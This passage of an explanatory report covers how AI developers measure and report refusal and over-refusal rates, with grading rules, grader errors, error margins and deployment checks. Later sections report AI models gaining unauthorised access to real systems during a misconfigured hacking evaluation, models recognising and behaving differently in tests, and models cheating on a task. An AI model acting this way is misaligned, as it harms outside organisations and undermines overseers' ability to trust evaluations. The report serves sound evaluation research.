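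The grader may also be less reliable in some languages. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a fact-checking study in which model graders had limited accuracy, especially in less widely used languages. That is a good reason to have fluent speakers check a sample of the grades in each language, even though the study did not involve safety tests.

Results on single requests are also weak evidence of how a model behaves in conversations. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention is typically not clear from any one message but may be clear from the whole exchange. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for single requests and conversations separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well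 as Mythos 5 in conversations. A developer that has tested only single requests should say so next to the figure it reports.

Many tests consist mostly of obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests, yet many of the hardest decisions concern ambiguous ones. A worried parent or an abusive ex-husband might ask, "How can I see where my daughter's phone is?" Experts will disagree about the best answer, and test designers may be tempted to drop any request that divides them.

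Dropping ambiguous requests makes grading more reliable but narrows the safety claim that the test can support. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, raised the graders' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 kinds of harmful request they judged most accurately. A developer could use such a selection to compare models, but could not claim to have tested harmful requests in general. The developer would do better to keep the ambiguous requests as a third group and report how often the model answered, declined or asked what the user wanted.

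### Refusal and over-refusal

A model can refuse every harmful request by refusing everything, so its refusal rate means little without its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses. An over-refusal test should use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a novelist's question about how detectives identify a poison, because almost any model would answer a request for a cake recipe.

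Suppose the developer with the 99% claim tests 400 harmless requests of this kind and the model refuses 48. It could then write:

> In our test, the model declined 990 of 1,000 harmful requests (99%) and 48 of 400 harmless requests that sounded risky (12%).

A hospital whose staff routinely ask about overdoses might prefer a rival model that scored 97% and 2% on the same tests. Most harmless requests are unlike the ones in the test, so the 12% does not mean that the model refuses 12% of all harmless requests.

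Both figures are needed to judge a new model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but the model had also become somewhat worse at handling single harmful requests. A launch post that mentioned only the first result would be accurate but misleading. OpenAI plots the two measures on one chart and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This is stronger evidence of progress than a higher refusal rate alone, which a company can achieve by making its model refuse more requests of all kinds.

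The second figure also helps to check construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should do so more closely than they do with scores on tests of other things. If the models that refuse harmful requests most often are always the ones that refuse harmless requests most often, the test may be measuring general caution.

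### The rule for a failure

Graders need a written rule for what counts as a failure, and two reasonable rules can turn the same answers into different rates. Suppose the 1,000 answers behind the 99% claim fall into four groups:

| What the model did | Answers | Rule A: full, usable help is a failure | Rule B: any usable help is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined and gave no help | 940 | Pass | Pass |
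| Tried to help but gave nothing usable | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Declined but still revealed something useful | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Gave full, usable help | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| **Published rate** | **1,000** | **99%** | **96%** |

Rule B counts four times as many failures as Rule A. It is better for fraud, where half a script may be enough to deceive someone. Rule A might suit a long technical task where fragments are little use. Neither rule strictly measures refusals, because both pass the model on 20 requests that it tried to help with. OpenAI calls its own measure "safe completion", since a model can respond safely without refusing. A developer that measures safe answers should not advertise the result as a refusal rate.

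The difference can be much larger in practice. One of Bin Safi's graders sorted 900 answers to jailbreaks into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. By its labels, the model complied with 16.9% of the requests but did not refuse 52.0%. A developer could truthfully say either that the model withheld harmful help 83% of the time or that it refused 48% of the time.

The rule must also cover awkward cases. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, tells its grader not to count a response as a refusal if it opens with a warning but then gives the harmful information.

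Incorrect instructions are harder to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model evidently tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. In OpenAI's tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, the score depends on whether the answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. The first rule is better for testing whether the model's training to refuse has failed, and the second for estimating danger. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, reports a separate rate for unsafe answers that someone could act on.

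Sometimes a model answers the opposite of the request, for example by explaining how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Bin Safi decided after the first round of grading to count these answers as evasions, not refusals. This and two other late decisions raised the share of answers not counted as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the share counted as compliant barely changed. A developer should therefore write its grading rule before it sees the answers. If it has to change the rule later, it should publish the rate under both versions.

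### How often graders make mistakes

Human graders disagree even when they have a written rule. In Bin Safi's study, two people graded the same 40 answers and agreed on 85% of them. They agreed on 79% of a second set of 38. Agreement was lowest on borderline answers. When the main model grader had called an answer evasive, the human graders chose the same label less than half the time. The samples were small, so these figures are rough.

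Most developers rely on model graders for large tests because human graders are slow and expensive. Bin Safi had eight model graders apply the same rule to the same 900 answers, and the share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest models marked the fewest answers as compliant and tended to mark harmful answers as evasive, especially when a jailbreak had presented the request as fiction or history. The other five models still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8%.

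On a second set of 900 answers, one small grader found no compliant answers. It still agreed with the main grader on 78% of the set, because most of the answers were refusals and both graders recognised those. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grader can spot failures. Bin Safi suggests publishing how many answers the grader put in each category, since a count of zero compliant answers next to hundreds of evasions would alert readers to the problem. The graders in the study replied with one label from a list of four. The study did not test models trained specifically for safety grading, so its findings may not apply to them.

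*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) found a similar problem with accuracy. People had marked 146 of 5,000 answers as harmful. An automated grader flagged 303 answers, including only 70 of the 146. It was right about 94% of the time because nearly all the answers were harmless. A grader that labeled every answer safe would have been right 97% of the time without finding any of the harmful ones. Most of the harmful answers that the automated grader missed had an educational or explanatory tone.

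Graders can also make attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated grader had marked as harmful, and people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other graders, tested on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variations of a request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms, because its many attempts produced answers that the grader wrongly marked as harmful.

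The "coin flip" result applies to difficult cases, so it does not mean that automated grades in a system card are right half the time. The researchers looked only at answers that the first grader had flagged. This left out the many plain refusals that are easy to grade, and the researchers could not count the harmful answers that the first grader had missed. They also tested only four open models.

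Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the graders agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Graders may also check for different things. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if at least two of three graders flag it. One of the three checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, while another also covers privacy and misinformation. The first grader therefore can't add much to a vote on whether an answer breaches privacy.

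Grader errors matter a great deal for a claimed refusal rate like 99% because there are so few failures. If the grader wrongly passed 10 of the 990 answers it counted as refusals, the model failed twice as often as the developer reported. People should therefore check a random sample of the answers that passed as well as those that failed. The developer can then use a formula to correct the rate for the grader's errors.

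### Comparing attack success rates

Differences in requests, graders and rules make it risky to compare attack success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is sound when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

They illustrate the first condition with a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method. The study generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and picked the most promising, but generated only one answer per request with the rival method. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model,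 though it used a different grader.

The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same grader. In a worked example from the paper, attacks on two models succeed half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more harmful answers from the second, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A customer would conclude that the second model was safer. This could happen in practice, because models have different styles of answering. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two graders in an earlier study often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

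The paper uses selected examples and does not estimate how many published comparisons are unsound. Its argument doesn't apply to testers who are only looking for weaknesses, since one real jailbreak proves that a weakness exists whatever the success rate. A developer that wants to say its model is "safer than competing models" should check the grader separately on each model's answers. It should also keep every answer and grade, because researchers often cannot fix a bad comparison afterwards without detailed records.

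Ulurmak and Kurban found little public evidence for such comparisons. In a survey of the research, they gathered published results for ten leading models on seven measures, including general ability, privacy and resistance to attack. Only two of the models had a directly reported result for resistance to 100 attack attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban describe 13 of the survey's 70 scores as estimates, but they label 27 entries that way in a separate table of sources. They say the two labels mean different things, so it is hard for readers to tell which scores rest on a published test.

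The researchers chose the audit's ten models themselves and combined results from tests with different requests, graders and numbers of attempts. They present the audit as an illustration and warn against using it as a ranking. It cannot show which model is safest, so a developer could not cite its scores as evidence that its own model is the safest.

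## Sample size, error margins and rare failures

A test covers only a sample of what users might ask, so its result can be misleading even if the developer chose the requests well and graded every answer correctly. A developer that counts 10 failures in 1,000 requests can report a 99% refusal rate, but another 1,000 requests written in the same way might have produced 6 failures or 15. The 99% therefore needs an error margin, and the size of that margin depends on how many requests there are and how they are related.

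### The margin around 99%

Much of today's practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which criticized AI researchers for usually reporting the highest score without checking whether chance could explain it. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set. The standard error measures how far the test score is likely to fall from the score on the whole set. For a failure rate *p* in *n* independent requests, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. Ten failures in 1,000 requests give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points and an interval of about 0.4% to 1.6%.

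This method is less accurate when failures are few. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, copes better. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the developer's result, the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true failure rate.

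But the developer's requests aren't independent, since it wrote each of its 50 base requests in 20 wordings. A model that answers one wording of a request for a phishing email is more likely to answer the others. Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, which is 0 if the result for one wording is no guide to the rest and 1 if all 20 wordings always get the same result. The design effect is the factor by which the grouping reduces the value of the sample:

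design effect = 1 + (wordings per request − 1) × correlation

If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 requests provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. The Wilson interval then runs from 0.2% to 4.2%, whereas the simpler method would put the lower end below zero. The developer's evidence is consistent with a refusal rate from 95.8% to 99.8%.

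The assumed correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller reports that on a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled once he allowed for the grouping, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. The correlation may differ for harmful requests, but a developer that has its results can calculate the effect of grouping from the number of failures in each group.

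| Test, with 10 failures in 1,000 requests | Worth about | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated requests | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 500 base requests in 2 wordings, correlation 0.3 | 769 | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| 50 base requests in 20 wordings, correlation 0.3 | 149 | 0.2% to 4.2% |
| 50 base requests in 20 wordings, all 10 failures from one of them | 101 | 0.2% to 5.4% |

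If the developer had used 500 base requests instead of 50 for the same number of tests, it could have said that its model refuses at least 98% of requests like these, rather than at least 95%. Readers can't discover this from a system card that lists "1,000 requests" but omits the number of base requests.

The interval also doesn't account for bias in the choice of requests. If the developer wrote 50 requests about fraud, the results don't provide an error margin for requests about self-harm.

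#### Which question the margin answers

The developer could avoid most of this uncertainty by making a claim only about the questions in the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in a February 2026 report, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for chance in which questions were included in the test.

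"Declined 990 of 1,000 requests in our test" is a claim about only the requests tested. The main uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers on a second run, and the grouping of the requests hardly matters. "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" is a claim about harmful requests in general, so it needs the wider interval. A developer that reports the narrow interval with this broader claim is overstating its evidence.

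#### What 1% means at scale

Even a 1% failure rate produces 10,000 harmful answers a month if a service receives 1 million harmful requests in that time. With the interval for 50 base requests, the number could be anywhere from about 2,300 to 42,000. These counts assume that real harmful requests resemble those in the test, and they don't measure severity, so 10,000 clumsy insults would look the same as 10,000 working scams. Still, a bank or a regulator can plan around a count more easily than a percentage.

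### Running the same request more than once

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A developer can reduce this source of error by sending each request several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, where the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Further repetition can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

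A developer that runs the same 1,000 requests five times should therefore average the five results for each request, rather than treat them as results from 5,000 separate requests. It should then calculate the error margin from those averages, grouped by base request as before.

Repeating each request also helps distinguish consistent failures from random ones. One model might always answer the same 10 of 1,000 requests and refuse the rest, while another has a 1% chance of answering any of them. A single run would probably show a refusal rate of about 99% for both, but only the first model has 10 specific weak points that its developer can find and fix. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents. The Princeton researchers ran agents five times on each task under identical conditions and found that the outcomes often differed.

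Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Lowering it to remove the randomness can shift the average score and even increase the variance.

### Claims that failures are very rare

Even if a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials all being free of failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 independent trials with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

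To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, as Pieces claimed for severe hallucinations, a company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure. A thousand trials without a failure provide almost no evidence for such a claim, because a model that fails on 1 request in 1,000, 100 times the claimed rate, would still have a 37% chance of passing them all.

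A large developer can afford to send 300,000 requests to a model, but writing 300,000 distinct requests is much harder. If it used 20 wordings of each base request, and results for wordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 2 million requests, made from 100,000 base requests. It would also have to estimate the correlation from another test, since a test without failures contains no information about how failures cluster.

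#### Forecasting from a smaller test

Researchers have looked for a cheaper way to learn about rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that requests which a model refuses in a test are not all equally safe. The model might have a 5% chance of answering one of them and a one-in-a-billion chance of answering another. The method has four steps:

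1. Estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer for each test request, by sending it many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
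4. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst request would be among, say, 100,000.

The team tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

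Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the team repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Two models with no failures on 1,000 requests may still have very different forecasts under this method, and the one with several near-failures needs more work before release. Jones and colleagues also show that the overall chance of a harmful answer can become high even when no single request reliably produces one, because many small chances add up.

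The forecasts are much weaker as support for an advertised rate. They have no error margins and depend on ten requests, so a different sample could change them substantially. A tenfold error could turn 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 10,000. The experiments extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the team expects the method to work at larger scales but did not check. The team also assumed that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt, which is a poor assumption for jailbreaks. A developer could publish a forecast if it labels it as a forecast and states the assumptions, but it should not present the forecast as "fails fewer than once in 100,000 requests".

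### Whether one model is safer than another

Suppose the developer's model refuses 99.0% of 1,000 independent requests and a rival refuses 98.5% of a different 1,000, giving 10 failures and 15. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 0.50 percentage points. The 95% interval for the developer's lead therefore runs from −0.5 to +1.5 points. Because the interval includes zero, this test does not establish which model refuses more often, even though the developer's lead would look clear on a bar chart.

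The developer would need about 7,700 independent requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, but his calculation is for a gap of three points, and the leading models often differ by much less than that on refusals.

Giving both models the same requests can help a great deal, because some requests are hard for every model and that difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Only the requests on which the models differ count. Suppose the rival fails on the same 10 requests as the developer's model and on 5 more. If the models were equally good, each of those 5 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and all 5 would come from the same model 1 time in 16. That is suggestive, but it misses the usual standard of 1 in 20. If the pattern held across 2,000 shared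 requests, there would be 10 such failures, and the chance would be 1 in 512. The same failure counts on separate sets of 2,000 requests would still miss the standard.

Pairing helps less when the models fail on different requests. If one model's 10 failures and the other's 15 had no overlap, the models would differ on 25 requests, split 10 to 15, and 25 coin tosses often split at least that unevenly. The developer also has to check for groups of related requests, because five extra failures on different wordings of one base request amount to a single piece of evidence.

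Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show the danger of reading scores without error margins. Dreadnought leads by about three points on two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead on the third is larger than chance would explain.

To claim that a new model is "as safe as" the old one, a developer needs an equivalence test, a method that NIST (2020) covers in a technical note on comparing instruments. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. The developer first decides how large a gap would matter, say one point, and then checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. The results above don't show that the new model is safer, and they would also fail the equivalence test because the interval reaches 1.5 points.

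### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the grades are correct. If people have checked a sample of a grader's decisions, the developer can correct the failure rate for grading errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to AI graders. The formula uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of safe answers it passes.

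true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader behind the 99% claim catches half of all real failures and passes 99.8% of safe answers. The corrected failure rate is then (0.01 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.998 − 1), or 1.6%, and the refusal rate falls from 99% to 98.4%. In 1,000 answers with 16 real failures, the grader would catch 8 of the failures and wrongly flag about 2 of the 984 safe answers, which gives the 10 failures the developer reported.

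The correction is fragile when failures are rare. If the grader's specificity were 99.0% instead of 99.8%, false alarms alone would explain all 10 reported failures, and the corrected rate would be zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to study reviews of scientific papers, with a grader whose specificity was 96.8%. Any observed rate below 3.2% would have produced a negative answer, which the researchers replaced with zero, so that grader would be no use for measuring a 1% failure rate. The calculation also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

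*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined automated graders of AI agents that handle transactions, and found that a reported failure rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some answers. After 1,000 passes with no reported failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, but it assumes the grader catches every failure. If people have established that the grader catches only a fifth of real failures, the limit is 1.5%.

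For a test of 1,000 requests, it is simpler to have people grade every answer. If that is too expensive and people check only a random sample of 300 of the 990 passes, they could find no failures and still have missed up to about 8 among the rest. The developer needs the formula mainly for tests too large for people to read, and should then include the uncertainty about the grader in the final interval. The human checks must also cover the same kinds of answer as the test.

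### Choosing the best result, and deciding when to stop

The intervals above are valid for one planned test. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 98.5%. A single test of 1,000 independent requests has about a 12% chance of showing 99% or better. If the developer runs ten such tests and publishes the best, the chance that it reports at least 99% is about 70%, and nothing in the published test would look wrong. This can also happen without any intent to mislead, for example when a team tries ten slightly different sets of instructions and keeps the one that scored highest. Testing the chosen version again on new requests would give an unbiased figure.

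Comparing models on many subjects makes false findings more likely. A developer that compares two equally safe models on 20 independent subjects, using the usual 5% significance threshold for each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The threshold for each subject is then 0.25%, which is strict and can hide real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the differences the developer reports as real. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sets a good example for reporting by applying that method to its main tests and labelling the remaining analyses exploratory.

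Deciding when to stop testing based on the score so far can badly distort the result. If a model's true refusal rate is 98.5%, a tester who checks the score after every 100 requests and stops as soon as it reaches 99% has a 56% chance of stopping at the first check. A developer should therefore fix the number of requests before testing starts. To keep the option of stopping early, it can use a sequential method, which allows for planned checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

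Developers sometimes find a serious weakness halfway through a test, and they should not have to finish the test before fixing it. But the repaired model is a different model, so earlier results should not count toward its sample size. It should also be tested on new requests, because the developer has just adjusted it to pass the old ones.

### What official guidance covers

Since the FTC leaves sample sizes and error margins to experts in the field, official guidance could influence a dispute about evidence. NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover setting objectives, choosing and running tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

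According to Princeton University, the draft separates variation caused by the randomness of a model's answers from variation caused by the choice of test questions. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompts, and it asks evaluators to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers argued that evaluators should also report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, not just the average, because a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one with frequent, harmless failures. That is good advice for refusal tests, where one answer about nerve agents matters more than many rude jokes.

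NIST's February report recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they are using, and it demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model on results from 22 language models. This method estimates how hard each question is and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions.

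This guidance wasn't written mainly for safety claims. The NIST draft focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to consider whether a test has enough questions and to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample, but it explicitly excludes refusal testing and attacks on safeguards. Developers can still use the statistics, since the arithmetic for 10 failures in 1,000 is the same whether the model gets sums wrong or writes phishing emails. However, they can't cite either document for an acceptable error margin on a refusal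 rate.

Guidance is closer for claims about whether a model gives dangerous help. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments by February 22 on a draft, SP 2400-801, announced under the heading *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a system. A developer has to measure it before saying that its model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon.

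## Checking that the tested system is the one people use

A refusal rate with a narrow error margin is still misleading if it comes from a different system than the one customers use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that four AI models would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so its result holds for the released model only if nothing relevant changed in between. A developer testing its own model can check this because it has both versions.

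### What can differ, and how to check it

| Difference | Does the result carry over? | Short test |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint (the saved version of the model) | Not automatically, since later training can change refusals on unrelated subjects | Rerun part of the test on the released version |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Only to products with the same instructions | Send the same requests with and without the instructions |
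| Filters | Only to products with the same filters at the same settings | Send requests that each filter should block |
| Tools, such as web search | No, because a model that won't describe a fraud may still carry out steps of one | Set the same harmful goals as tasks, with the tools on, in a sealed environment |
| Reasoning settings (how long the model works before answering) | Not automatically | Use the lowest and highest settings that customers can choose |
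| Account enforcement | Yes for single requests, but not for repeated attacks if the testers' accounts were exempt from bans | Attack from an ordinary account and record when the developer blocks it |
| App or developer interface | Only if the prompt, filters and settings match | Send the same requests through both |
| Fine-tuning (further training by a customer) or open release of the weights | No | Fine-tune a copy on harmless data and rerun the test; run open weights without filters |

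A short test can catch a large change but usually misses a small one. Suppose the developer with the 99% claim sends 200 unrelated harmful requests to the released product, and orders a full retest if the product answers six or more. If the true failure rate is still 1%, the check will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check will catch the change about 94% of the time. But if the rate has only doubled, to 2%, the check will miss the change nearly 80% of the time. Adding requests that the model refused on some runs and answered on others would make the check more sensitive, though the developer should count those separately.

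Several settings may change at once, so testers should run the final check on the live product, using an account they bought as any customer would.

A test result can depend on which filters were running. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos's safeguards are more permissive, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test showing that Fable 5.2 resists biology jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 does too. Developers also switch filters off to measure what a model can do. Those tests help them decide which safeguards a product needs, but they don't measure the product's refusal rate.

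Downloaded copies of an open model are even harder to vouch for, because further training may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers often have no practical way to detect or fix what others do with such a model. In the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they found that about three quarters had safety-specific fields, but these often gave general warnings without describing a test or the conditions under which the model becomes less safe. A developer that reports a refusal rate for the original download can't claim the same rate for modified copies, but it could fine-tune several copies itself and report how far the rate fell.

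### A test environment that was not sealed

Developers can also be wrong about the conditions of their tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises involving an outside testing company, Irregular. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the open internet without either company knowing. While searching for their fictional targets, three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

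Anthropic found the three incidents, the earliest from April, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. By then it had also concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, so the misconfiguration was only part of the explanation.

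Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

A test plan is evidence only of what the testers intended. Before a refusal test, the developer can send a request that the filter should block and confirm that the filter blocks it. The developer can also save the instructions the model actually received and the version number the server returned. Repeating these checks afterwards would show whether anyone changed the system during the test.

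### Models that recognise a test

Even if every setting matches, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If this makes the model more careful, the developer will measure a higher refusal rate than customers see.

The UK AI Security Institute found signs of this problem, summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. The 96% figure does not come from a refusal test, and it doesn't show that considering the possibility of a test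 changed Claude's behaviour.

Other measures give lower figures because they count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this was influencing a substantive choice. Anthropic's automated judge found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

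Models from other developers can recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

#### Why a better average does not help

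*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in tests and 94% in use, the differential is 5 percentage points.

An average score across test-like and ordinary conditions cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two. One model might always behave well in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the runs use each condition, both models score 50%. More runs would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show which model is which, so the tester has to measure the two conditions separately.

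If a model suspects that it is being tested, the effect on a safety claim depends on the kind of claim. "Testers found a jailbreak" remains true whatever the model suspected. A measured rate becomes less reliable, and a claim that some behaviour stays below a limit may be false. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims that it schemes less than 10% of the time in actual use. If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

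The gap can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers compared tests of AI agents with similar situations in real use, where the agents met warnings or restrictions during long tasks (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved scores in opposite directions. Those tasks were quite unlike a list of harmful requests, so a developer can't assume that such a list understates its model's refusal rate for the same reason.

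### How developers measure the effect

The simplest method is to compare how often a model says it is being tested during tests and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam said this about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use. Jailbreak tests were the exception. The developers had expected this because Beam sometimes remarks that a user is attempting a jailbreak, which they think may help it resist.

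A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. This doesn't prove that the models behaved differently during tests, and the classifier might partly have picked up differences in subject or style. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

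A more direct method is to change what the model is told and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and a model that is told it is being tested may not react like one that infers it. Still, the experiment measures the size of an effect, and cheema complains that effect sizes are largely missing from Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models.

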